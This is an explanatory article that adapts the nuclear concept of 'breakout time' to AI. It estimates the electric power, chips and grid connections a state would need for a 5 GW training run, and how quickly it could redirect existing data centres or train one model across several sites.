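# Electric power and grid connections as the limit on AI breakout

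## What breakout means and why electricity might set its pace

Building a highly capable AI model requires a training run, a continuous computation that keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, and the largest ones that companies now plan would each draw as much electricity as a big city. A government that wanted to train a far larger model than its rivals would need chips, buildings and electric power at the same time.

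Analysts borrowed the term "breakout" from nuclear policy. In AI, it means a state's rapid move from its current AI capacity to a training run large enough to threaten a decisive lead. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the end of that training run. It depends on which input takes longest to arrive, and since about 2024 many people in the industry have pointed to electricity as that input.

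### Breakout in nuclear policy

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, raise that share to less than 5 percent for power-reactor fuel and to about 90 percent for weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that a country able to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes can usually make enough for a weapon too. An enrichment plant is therefore latent capacity, meaning equipment that serves ordinary uses now but that its owner could use for a breakout.

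Nuclear breakout time is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Analysts usually measure this against the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, of 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a common description of that amount as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-like weapon. Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which the country's centrifuges can do it. The existing stockpile matters a great deal because most of the work comes early. Enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

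Estimates of Iran's breakout time have varied widely. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and its estimated breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal cut the working centrifuges to 5,060 and the stockpile to 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent, which raised the estimate to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

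The figure covers only the material, and in 2022 US officials allowed about a year for the other steps in making a weapon. It also measures capacity and not intent. The Arms Control Association notes that "Every country has a breakout timeline." The one-year breakout estimate covered only the plants that Iran had declared, although US officials thought Iran likelier to use secret ones, a route that the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls a "sneak-out". Any outside estimate is mostly guesswork without the number and location of the centrifuges. IAEA inspectors left Iran after the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, and The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) lists both among the unknowns.

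### What carries over to AI and what does not

The idea of latent capacity applies to AI almost unchanged. Most chips used to run models for customers in ordinary data centres can also train models, so a state with a large AI industry has some capacity for breakout whether or not it plans to use it.

The arithmetic carries over as well. A state can pursue chips, buildings and power in parallel, so it waits only as long as the slowest of them takes:

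breakout time = max(time for chips, time for buildings, time for power) + length of the training run

The input that takes longest to obtain sets the pace of a breakout, and more of any other input would not speed it up. US officials reasoned this way about Iran in 2015. They allowed a year for the nuclear material and a year for the rest of the weapon, and since Iran could do both at once, they expected a bomb in about a year. For AI, buildings seem unlikely to be the slowest input. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, gives 12 months as the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre and about 4 months as the fastest build of any frontier data centre so far. These times are a poor guide to the average, but a state attempting a breakout would try to match them.

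Analysts measure training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, but no number of FLOP serves as a threshold for AI breakout the way 25 kilograms does for nuclear breakout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that the FLOP needed for a given capability have fallen about threefold each year. On that trend, a model that needs a 5-gigawatt training run today would need a little under 0.6 gigawatts two years from now, with the same type of chips and a run of the same length. The AI definition of breakout therefore compares a state with its rivals instead of setting a fixed threshold.

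Running for longer also helps less in AI training than in uranium enrichment. A country with few centrifuges can run them for longer and still end up with enough uranium for a bomb. A state short of power cannot extend its training run indefinitely, because chips and methods improve in the meantime, and a shorter run that starts later on better equipment will overtake it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), chip performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods 3-fold and spending on training runs 3.5-fold, so the effective computing speed that a developer can start with grows about 14-fold a year.

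A run of length *d* that has to end by a fixed date must start *d* earlier, on equipment that is worse by a factor of e^(−*gd*), where *g* is the growth rate. Its total output is proportional to *d*·e^(−*gd*), which peaks at *d* = 1/*g*. With *g* = ln 14.4, or about 2.67 a year, the peak comes at 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Dividing the size of the run by that time gives the slowest useful rate of computation, which determines the power. When progress is slower, longer runs are useful. For the slower growth that international restrictions on computing might bring, the same paper uses a limit of 740 days, and a run of that length needs less than a fifth of the power.

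AI also has no inspectorate, and no treaty obliges a state to declare its chips the way Iran's safeguards agreement obliged it to declare its nuclear material. Some authors imagine such a treaty and use "breakout" more narrowly, to mean a secret advance by one party to an agreed pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, installed computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while both sides comply, so the time the follower would need to catch the halted leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months by month 24. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and the scenario is invented, but breakout time shrinks wherever latent capacity grows, even if nobody has decided to break out.

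### Why rivals watch each other's capacity

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will deter one another in AI somewhat as they do with nuclear weapons, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, might locate its rivals' missile submarines and mobile launchers and so gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. No rival could safely wait for that, so a state that saw another bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by striking the data centres. Because each state expects this, each has reason not to make the bid. This deterrence works only if rivals learn of the project in time to sabotage it. Outsiders can hardly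 judge a half-trained model, but they may be able to judge how much computing power a state could use and how soon, so each side has reason to track the other's capacity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would go as far as striking data centres, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either going to war over ostensibly harmless activity. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring rivals is harder than the proposal allows.

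### Power, energy and the route to the chips

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts while it boils. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, due to restart in 2028 under a deal with Microsoft, will supply 835 MW. Six such reactors would supply about 5 GW. Energy is power multiplied by time. One gigawatt for an hour is a gigawatt-hour, and one gigawatt for a year is 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

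Critical IT power is the power drawn by a data centre's servers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that over 80 GW of data centres could come online in the United States by 2030 and consume over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running at full power all year would consume only about 700 TWh. One possible explanation is that the 80 GW covers only critical IT power. From here on, a figure in gigawatts means facility power unless labelled otherwise.

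The distinction between power and energy matters for breakout. A run that drew 5 GW for 100 days would use 12 TWh. CSIS estimates that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national demand. That implies a national total of about 4,000 TWh, so the run would use about 0.3 percent of a year's American electricity. A large country has that much energy, but it may not have 5 GW of spare generating and grid capacity where the chips are, in every hour of the run.

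Electricity reaches those places through a chain of equipment. A generator produces it at up to a few tens of kilovolts, and a transformer beside the power station raises the voltage to several hundred kilovolts so that less power is lost as heat in the lines. Ignoring some detail about alternating current, a line that delivers power *P* at voltage *V* carries a current *I* = *P*/*V* and loses *I*²*R* in the resistance *R* of the wire. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Transmission lines then carry the power across country. A single 500-kilovolt circuit typically carries between 1 and 3 GW, depending on its length, so a site that draws 5 GW needs several.

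The lines end at a substation, where switches can isolate a fault and large transformers bring the voltage back down to a few tens of kilovolts. Smaller transformers at the data centre reduce it to a few hundred volts for the chip hall, and power supplies in or near the racks convert the power to the low-voltage direct current that chips run on.

A site is energised when it has its connection and supply and can run at the stated power. One missing part prevents this, so a state could have idle power stations in one region and a warehouse full of chips in another, and still be waiting for a transformer. The grid as a whole must also match supply to demand at every moment. CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity in the United States at national level, and concludes that each new gigawatt of data-centre demand needs another gigawatt of dependable generation in the same planning region.

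### How power became the worry

Chips were the main shortage in AI in 2022 and 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, buyers ordered more of Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training, than Nvidia and its suppliers could deliver, and they waited months for their orders. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so governments were also treating chips as the thing to track.

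Attention then turned to electricity. Technology companies signed several deals for nuclear power during 2024, and by 2025 CSIS was calling electricity the "binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It reported waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and said the biggest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had. In Memphis, xAI faced a long wait for a grid connection, so it rented portable gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power station.

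The shortage had been building for years. US electricity consumption had barely grown since 2007, and utilities had planned for little growth. Rated generating capacity rose by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid planners count only the share of each plant's rating that they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 84 percent for coal plants, 34 percent for onshore wind farms and 13 percent for solar farms. Wind and solar were replacing coal, so by CSIS's rough estimate dependable capacity stayed flat or even fell.

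CSIS wrote its paper to argue for a faster American build-out, and its main evidence is what developers pay for and complain about. That is good evidence about commercial firms in the United States, but weaker evidence about a state that can order other customers off the grid. Even for the firms, the claim that power becomes the limit before chips do is disputed. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists electricians, elite engineers, capital and public hostility to data centres among the limits on the AI race.

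### Two questions and the 5 GW case

Does power, rather than chips, determine how fast a state could scale up a training run, and would building the power supply warn its rivals? Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include a question similar to the first among some 400 open research questions: how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. They also warn that deterrence by sabotage is stable only while states can see well into each other's projects. Even if power sets the pace, rivals may not get a warning. A state that spends years building new power lines may give years of warning, but one that diverts power from its existing data centres builds little that rivals could photograph.

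A hypothetical state makes both questions concrete. It has 10 GW of AI data centres, none above 1 GW, and wants one training run that draws 5 GW. That size is ambitious but plausible, since CSIS reports that Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, anticipates data centres on that scale. The state has twice the capacity it needs, but its data centres are already in use, and no single site could carry more than a fifth of the run. It must either make at least five sites work as one, displacing half its ordinary computing, or build a new site.

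For this 5 GW case, the analyst first calculates how many chips 5 GW can power, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed), and how many FLOP they can complete in the months available for the run. The analyst then estimates what share of the existing 10 GW the state could redirect, and how quickly. Any shortfall has to come from new supply, through either a grid connection or on-site generation (power plants at or beside the data centre for its own use), and each has its own waiting time. The analyst compares those times with the time the chips would take to arrive, and tries the result on the United States and China. Finally, the analyst estimates what a rival could see at each stage and its warning time, which is the interval between its first reliable sign of the build-out and the moment the capacity is energised.

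## How to work out the power a training run needs

The facility power a training run needs is the number of chips multiplied by the power each chip adds to the site's load. The number of chips is the run's total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can complete in the time available.

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × run length in seconds)

facility power = chips × facility watts per chip

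The 5 GW case starts from the power, so the analyst runs the same steps in reverse.

FLOP = (facility power ÷ facility watts per chip) × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × run length in seconds

The arithmetic is simple, but plausible values for some of the factors differ by a factor of two or more.

### Speed, utilisation and run length

A chip's peak speed is the most operations a second it can perform in theory. The speed is higher when the chip uses fewer bits to store each number, but the numbers are then rounded more coarsely. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4×10¹² FLOP a second per watt on 16-bit numbers. The chip is rated at 700 W, so its peak speed is about 0.98×10¹⁵ FLOP a second. On 8-bit numbers the speed roughly doubles to 1.98×10¹⁵.

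An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, so a run's FLOP total can double because the developer changed the number format. As of August 2025, most recent models had trained on 16-bit numbers, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that by 2026 most frontier runs appeared to use 8 bits. The worked example below starts with 16 bits and then gives the 8-bit result.

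Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve over a real run. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and EPRI puts most large runs at 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, an H100 completes about 0.34×10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Electricity use falls less than speed, and servers in a large training run still draw 70 to 80 percent of their rated power on average, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

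Many recent frontier runs have lasted close to 100 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, Meta trained Llama 405B for 90, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120. The example uses 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

### Watts per chip

A chip's power rating is less than half of the power a site needs to run it. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rest from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system, which uses the B200, the successor to the H100. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a set of charts from the Japanese bank, lists the B200 at 1,200 W. Ordinary processors, memory and other server parts multiply that by 1.53, to about 1,840 W. Network switches and management computers multiply it by another 1.14, to about 2,090 W, which is the critical IT power. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it by 1.4, to about 2,930 W.

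The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips account for about 40 percent of the facility's power at peak operation. Cooling and losses use more than a quarter, and the other server components use about a fifth.

The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the ratio of facility power to critical IT power, and it varies most from site to site. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE is higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 over 2025, and at that PUE the chips' share would be about 53 percent. The lower PUE probably explains most of the gap between Epoch's 40 percent and the International Energy Agency's figure of 50 to 60 percent of energy for the largest cloud sites, which Ritchie reports in *How much electricity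 does AI consume?*

For the H100, Newkirk and colleagues start from the power that real servers draw instead of their ratings. A server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kW on average during training and 8.5 kW at most. They multiply the maximum by the PUE that the site exceeds in only 1 percent of hours, then add a 5 percent margin. This gives a site with 100,000 H100s a design load of roughly 131 MW, or 1,310 W per chip. The maximum server draw is 1,063 W per chip, so the implied PUE is about 1.17 after removing the margin.

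EPRI uses about 1,500 W per chip, compared with 1,310 W in the example. EPRI starts with the server's rating of 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, and adds the overheads of a large cluster. xAI's Memphis data centre fits this estimate, with a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. At 1,500 W per chip, the same power would support 13 percent fewer chips than in the example.

### The 5 GW case on H100s

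Grok 3 is a test case for the method. EPRI estimates that the run took roughly 4×10²⁶ FLOP. In 120 days at 35 percent utilisation, one H100 completes about 3.6×10²¹ FLOP, so the method gives about 112,000 chips and 147 MW. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s at its 150 MW site. The match shows that the factors are consistent with one another, but it is weak confirmation of the method because outsiders probably estimated the FLOP from the number of chips and the dates.

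For the 5 GW case, the result is:

5 GW ÷ 1,310 W ≈ 3.8 million H100s

3.8 million × 0.98×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP

With 16-bit numbers, the total is a little under 10²⁸ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and about 1.3×10²⁸ at 40 percent. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation it is about 2.3×10²⁸, although EPRI cautions that lower precision may reduce utilisation or make training less effective. The 16-bit figure is about 28 times the estimate for Grok 3 and about 100 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives as typical of recent frontier training.

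### How newer chips change the answer

Rubin is Nvidia's newest AI chip, and Nvidia lists its peak speed as 4×10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5×10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. One Rubin chip counts as about four H100-equivalents by the 16-bit measure and almost nine by the 8-bit measure, which Epoch uses. Nvidia also specifies 40,000 chips for a 100 MW site. That is 2,500 W per chip, so 5 GW would run 2 million chips.

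The 2,500 W figure looks optimistic, because MUFG rates the chip alone at 2,300 W. At that rating, 40,000 chips would use 92 MW and leave only 8 MW for the other processors, the network and the cooling. Nvidia gives the figure only for sites that use Nvidia's design with a feature called MaxLPS. The figure probably assumes that the chips run well below their rated power, in which case they may not reach their peak speed.

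A more cautious estimate uses Epoch's overheads, which multiply the 2,300 W by 2.44 to give about 5,600 W per chip, so 5 GW would run only 0.9 million chips. This may be too pessimistic, since Rubin uses liquid cooling and MUFG expects sites designed for it to devote more than 90 percent of their power to computing.

| Chip and source of the watts | Facility watts per chip | Chips in 5 GW | FLOP in 100 days, 16-bit | FLOP in 100 days, 8-bit |
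|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, design load from Newkirk and colleagues | 1,310 | 3.8 million | 1.1×10²⁸ | 2.3×10²⁸ |
| H100, rating × 2.44 | 1,710 | 2.9 million | 0.9×10²⁸ | 1.8×10²⁸ |
| Rubin, site figure from Nvidia | 2,500 | 2.0 million | 2.4×10²⁸ | 10.6×10²⁸ |
| Rubin, rating × 2.44 | 5,600 | 0.9 million | 1.1×10²⁸ | 4.7×10²⁸ |

All four rows assume 35 percent utilisation. With the same overheads for both chips, moving from the H100 to Rubin raises the total by about a quarter on 16-bit numbers and 2.7-fold on 8-bit numbers. Most of the gain from the newer chip therefore depends on training with 8-bit numbers.

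The two chips are nearly four years apart, so the 2.7-fold gain amounts to about 30 percent a year, which is within the usual range. Performance per watt has grown by 40 percent a year among leading AI chips, doubling about every two years, and by 26 percent a year in a broader set of chips that EPRI cites, doubling every three years. Nvidia's site figure implies a faster rate of nearly 50 percent a year.

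A state cannot count on these gains for chips it already owns. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest data centres, estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of critical IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or almost 50 percent more computing per watt. After Epoch's standard allowances for cooling, 5 GW would support about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at sites like New Carlisle and about 4.2 million at sites like Colossus 2. The 3.8 million in the 5 GW case is therefore a reasonable figure for existing capacity, though a state that relied on less efficient Chinese chips would have fewer.

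### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030

Commercial developers may reach runs of this size without a breakout. EPRI forecasts that the largest individual training runs will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI breaks the growth in power into three trends.

growth in power = growth in FLOP ÷ (growth in run length × growth in performance per watt)

In recent years, the FLOP used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold, and performance per watt 1.4-fold. With these rates, the formula gives 2.27-fold annual growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold growth that EPRI finds in the power of the largest runs.

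EPRI assumes that FLOP will grow 4.2-fold a year until 2030, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and that performance per watt will grow 33 to 52 percent a year. The lower figure is the average of the 26 and 40 percent trends, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit numbers. EPRI assumes that run length will grow only 10 to 20 percent a year, because developers racing to release new models have less room to extend runs that already exceed 100 days. Random combinations of the three rates gave a median growth in power of 2.6-fold a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

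This modest spread in growth rates leads to a wide range of power estimates after five years. The fitted trend is about 80 MW at the start of 2025, below Grok 3's actual 150 MW. By the start of 2030, it reaches 4.1 GW if power grows 2.2-fold a year, 9.5 GW at 2.6-fold, and 16.4 GW at 2.9-fold.

The three trends may also affect one another. If runs cannot get much longer, developers might build bigger clusters to keep FLOP growing at the old rate, or they might accept slower growth. The upper part of the range assumes they build bigger clusters. EPRI therefore treats a continuation of the 2.2-fold trend as a more conservative forecast. Its data on AI supercomputers show even slower growth of 1.95-fold a year, which would take 80 MW to about 2.3 GW by 2030.

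The forecast does not model whether anyone can supply or pay for this much power. EPRI says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically has a capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips. At that rate, a new site for the 5 GW case would cost about $150 billion, and one for a 16 GW run nearly $500 billion.

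Epoch's later publications stay within the range. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, which is close to the median. Epoch reported in September 2026, in a study listed in its *AI energy use*, that the record for critical IT power at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of the forecast range, although a site's capacity can grow faster or slower than the largest run. Anthropic predicted faster growth in 2025, with frontier runs needing 5 GW networked clusters by 2027.

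At EPRI's growth rates, the largest commercial training run would reach 5 GW between late 2028 and spring 2030. A state that wanted a decisive lead from a run of that size would have to finish it before then.

### How estimates go wrong

Many published figures in gigawatts leave out part of the load. Epoch AI lists a planned expansion of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.8 GW of critical IT power and 2.2 GW of supplied power, and news reports could quote either. Across the 96 data centres that Epoch AI covers, critical IT power totals 15.1 GW and facility power 19.6 GW. If the 5 GW in the worked case were critical IT power, the state would need a supply of 6 to 7 GW.

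The error is larger when a figure covers the chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. Fifteen million H100s at 700 W each would draw 10.5 GW, so that figure seems to cover only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' ratings by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling, and estimates a total of about 30 GW. An analyst who divided 5 GW by 700 W would credit the state with 7.1 million H100s, almost twice the correct number.

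Capacity and average draw are also easy to confuse. Epoch AI finds that large data centres typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A training run keeps its servers busier, but on Newkirk and colleagues' figures a site with a design load of 5 GW would still average only about 4 GW. Over 100 days it would consume about 10 TWh, compared with 12 TWh at a constant 5 GW. The supply must still cover the peak, because a single server's power draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds and all the servers in a run tend to change together. A rival that measured an average draw of 4 GW should therefore infer that the site's capacity is about 5 GW.

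A campus's total power is a poor guide to the size of any run on it. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which may eventually reach 2.2 GW, could support one very large run, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models or for serving customers. Developers also spend most of their research computing on experiments and on models they never release. Ostrovsky cites estimates that the final training run took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. In a breakout, a government could give a whole campus to one run. The campus total would then be an upper limit on that site's contribution, but the state could add other sites.

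The length of a run affects the power it needs as much as any technical factor. A run of 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP needs 5 GW if it lasts 100 days, but 2.5 GW if it lasts 200. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon-180B model for 180 days, and EPRI cites 14 to 15 months as the longest run worth making. The optimum calculated earlier was shorter, at four and a half months, because it assumed that spending on training also grew 3.5-fold a year. A state with a fixed power supply benefits only from better chips and methods, which together improve about 4.1-fold a year, so its best run length is 1/ln 4.1 years, or about eight and a half months. At that length, the 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP run needs 1.9 GW, which two of the state's existing 1 GW sites could supply.

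## Power a state could redirect from existing uses

The fastest way to power a breakout is to take over data centres that are already running. They have chips, buildings and grid connections, so the state only has to decide whose work to stop and then make the sites train one model together. In the 5 GW case, half of the state's 10 GW would be enough in theory.

### How much AI capacity already exists

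Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The estimate counts nearly every AI chip that the five largest makers had sold since 2022 and assumes that all of them run at full power at once, so the capacity in use was probably lower. Epoch multiplied the chips' power by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling. This may be too high, since the documentation for its *AI Chip Sales* puts a site's power at roughly twice that of its chips. Some chips had also not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. Either correction lowers the total to about 24 GW, and both together lower it to about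 19 GW.

Electricity use provides a separate check on capacity at the end of 2025. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner*. Adding a proportional share of cooling and other overheads gives an average draw of about 17 GW in 2025 and 30 GW in 2026. Because capacity grew steeply during 2025, an average of 17 GW fits a year-end capacity of 30 GW better than one of 19 GW.

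The total has grown since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If performance per watt improved 1.4-fold, power grew nearly 1.9-fold, which would put the world total above 50 GW by late 2026. Ostrovsky was more cautious in July 2026 and still compared the total to New York's peak. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years.

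About 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those shares of 30 GW are roughly 22 GW and 3 GW, so the hypothetical state's 10 GW falls between the two countries' capacities at the end of 2025.

### Whose work the state would have to stop

AI companies use some of their chips for research and training and the rest for inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between the two, and research had a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Final training runs take less than a quarter of the research half, so the run that produces the next model probably uses no more than an eighth of the chips, even at a leading company.

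At the end of 2025, no AI developer was using enough chips for the 5 GW run. The run needs about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI, which probably used the most, was using about 1.7 million. The five largest developers together used about 6.1 million, under half of the world's running capacity. Cloud customers, smaller AI companies and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media used the rest. Google as a whole came closest. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which around 4 million were running. That would just have been enough, but Google would have had to take back the roughly half of its machine-learning capacity that goes to its cloud business and stop nearly all of its other AI work.

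If the invented state's 10 GW had the same mix of users as the world's, its leading developers would use about 3.8 GW, of which about 1.9 GW would go to research. The state could stop all of that research without turning away any customers. It would have to take the other 3.1 GW from chatbots, cloud customers and social media companies. If it had friendly neighbours whose data centres had room, it could serve many of its own users from there. The distance would add little delay for chatbot users. Long and Lee (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute paper, that a signal takes about 0.17 seconds to travel from New York to Tokyo, while a long chatbot answer can take 20 seconds to generate.

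The United States would need to instruct only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Epoch's study of an AI Manhattan Project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how far the United States could take this route if it also kept buying chips. In their scenario, the government pools the private sector's AI chips and invests 0.8 percent of GDP a year, or about $244 billion, the same share as the Apollo programme at its peak. They assume ample money and political support, so that only physical limits remain. They conclude that the project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and nearly nine times that of the 5 GW run on 8-bit numbers.

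They estimate the size of the run in two ways. In the first, three years of Apollo-scale spending, with 80 percent going to hardware that gets 1.3 times cheaper per FLOP each year, would buy enough chips for 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. In the second, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies to get 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimate would complete about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. At the 40 percent utilisation they use elsewhere, and with 8-bit numbers, 27 million H100s would complete about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to their headline figure.

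Berg and Ho estimate that those chips would need 7.4 GW. They accept that power stations above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, but they expect government backing to shorten that. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants for 2027, which would power the whole run for about $8 billion. The government could also enlarge a site already under way and take the missing power from nearby plants. They estimate that this would use about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity for the Abilene site, or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's for the Homer City site. They conclude that power would not limit the project before chips did.

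AI spending and the supply of chips have both grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-scale budget, without any national project. If 72 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 went to the United States, the country had about 14 million by then. At 2.6-fold annual growth, it would pass 27 million before the end of 2026, a year earlier than the study assumed.

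But the power estimate looks too low. It allows only 274 W for each H100-equivalent (7.4 GW across 27 million). The Colossus 2 site needs roughly 1,200 W of facility power per H100-equivalent, and even Nvidia's optimistic site figure for Rubin is about 285 W. The likely cause is that Berg and Ho scaled power down for 40 percent utilisation, which they list among their power inputs. Chips at 40 percent utilisation still draw most of their rated power, so utilisation should not reduce the power supply. Without that reduction, the run needs about 18 GW, twice the new gas capacity that Berg and Ho counted on. Making up the difference from nearby plants would take about 10 percent of Texas's capacity or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's.

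The study also assumes a single enormous site, to make the test for power as hard as possible. Commercial developers are not building anything that large. Epoch AI's site records list Colossus 2 as the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, the largest listed for early 2028, would have 3.7 million, about a seventh of what the study's scenario requires.

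Berg and Ho's claim that chips would run out before power is much weaker in 2026, because there are more chips and they need more power than Berg and Ho expected. Their estimate of the gain from pooling existing capacity holds up better, and it matters more for a state that only wants to redirect what it has. They calculate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, even with no new power. Based on 2025 figures, pooling the capacity of the five largest developers would give it 3.5 times as much, before adding any cloud capacity.

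### Training one model at several sites

No site in the 5 GW case exceeds 1 GW, so the run has to span at least five sites. In one common method, each site gets a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. Each site trains its copy for a while, then sends the changes to a central point, which averages the changes from all sites and sends the result back. Developers can also split the model itself between sites, but the sites then have to exchange data constantly.

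Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, write the time for one exchange as

*T* = 2*d*/*c* + *D*/*B*

where *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of the signal, *D* the size of the update and *B* the bandwidth, meaning how much data the link carries each second. Every site has to wait for the slowest exchange to finish.

For two sites 1,000 km apart, the first term is tiny. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre, so the round trip takes 0.01 seconds. The second term is much larger. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in 16 bits each, has an update of 32 terabits, which takes 3.2 seconds to cross a link of 10 terabits a second. If a training step takes *t* seconds, the sites exchange updates every *k* steps, and they stop computing during the exchange, the run goes at this share of full speed:

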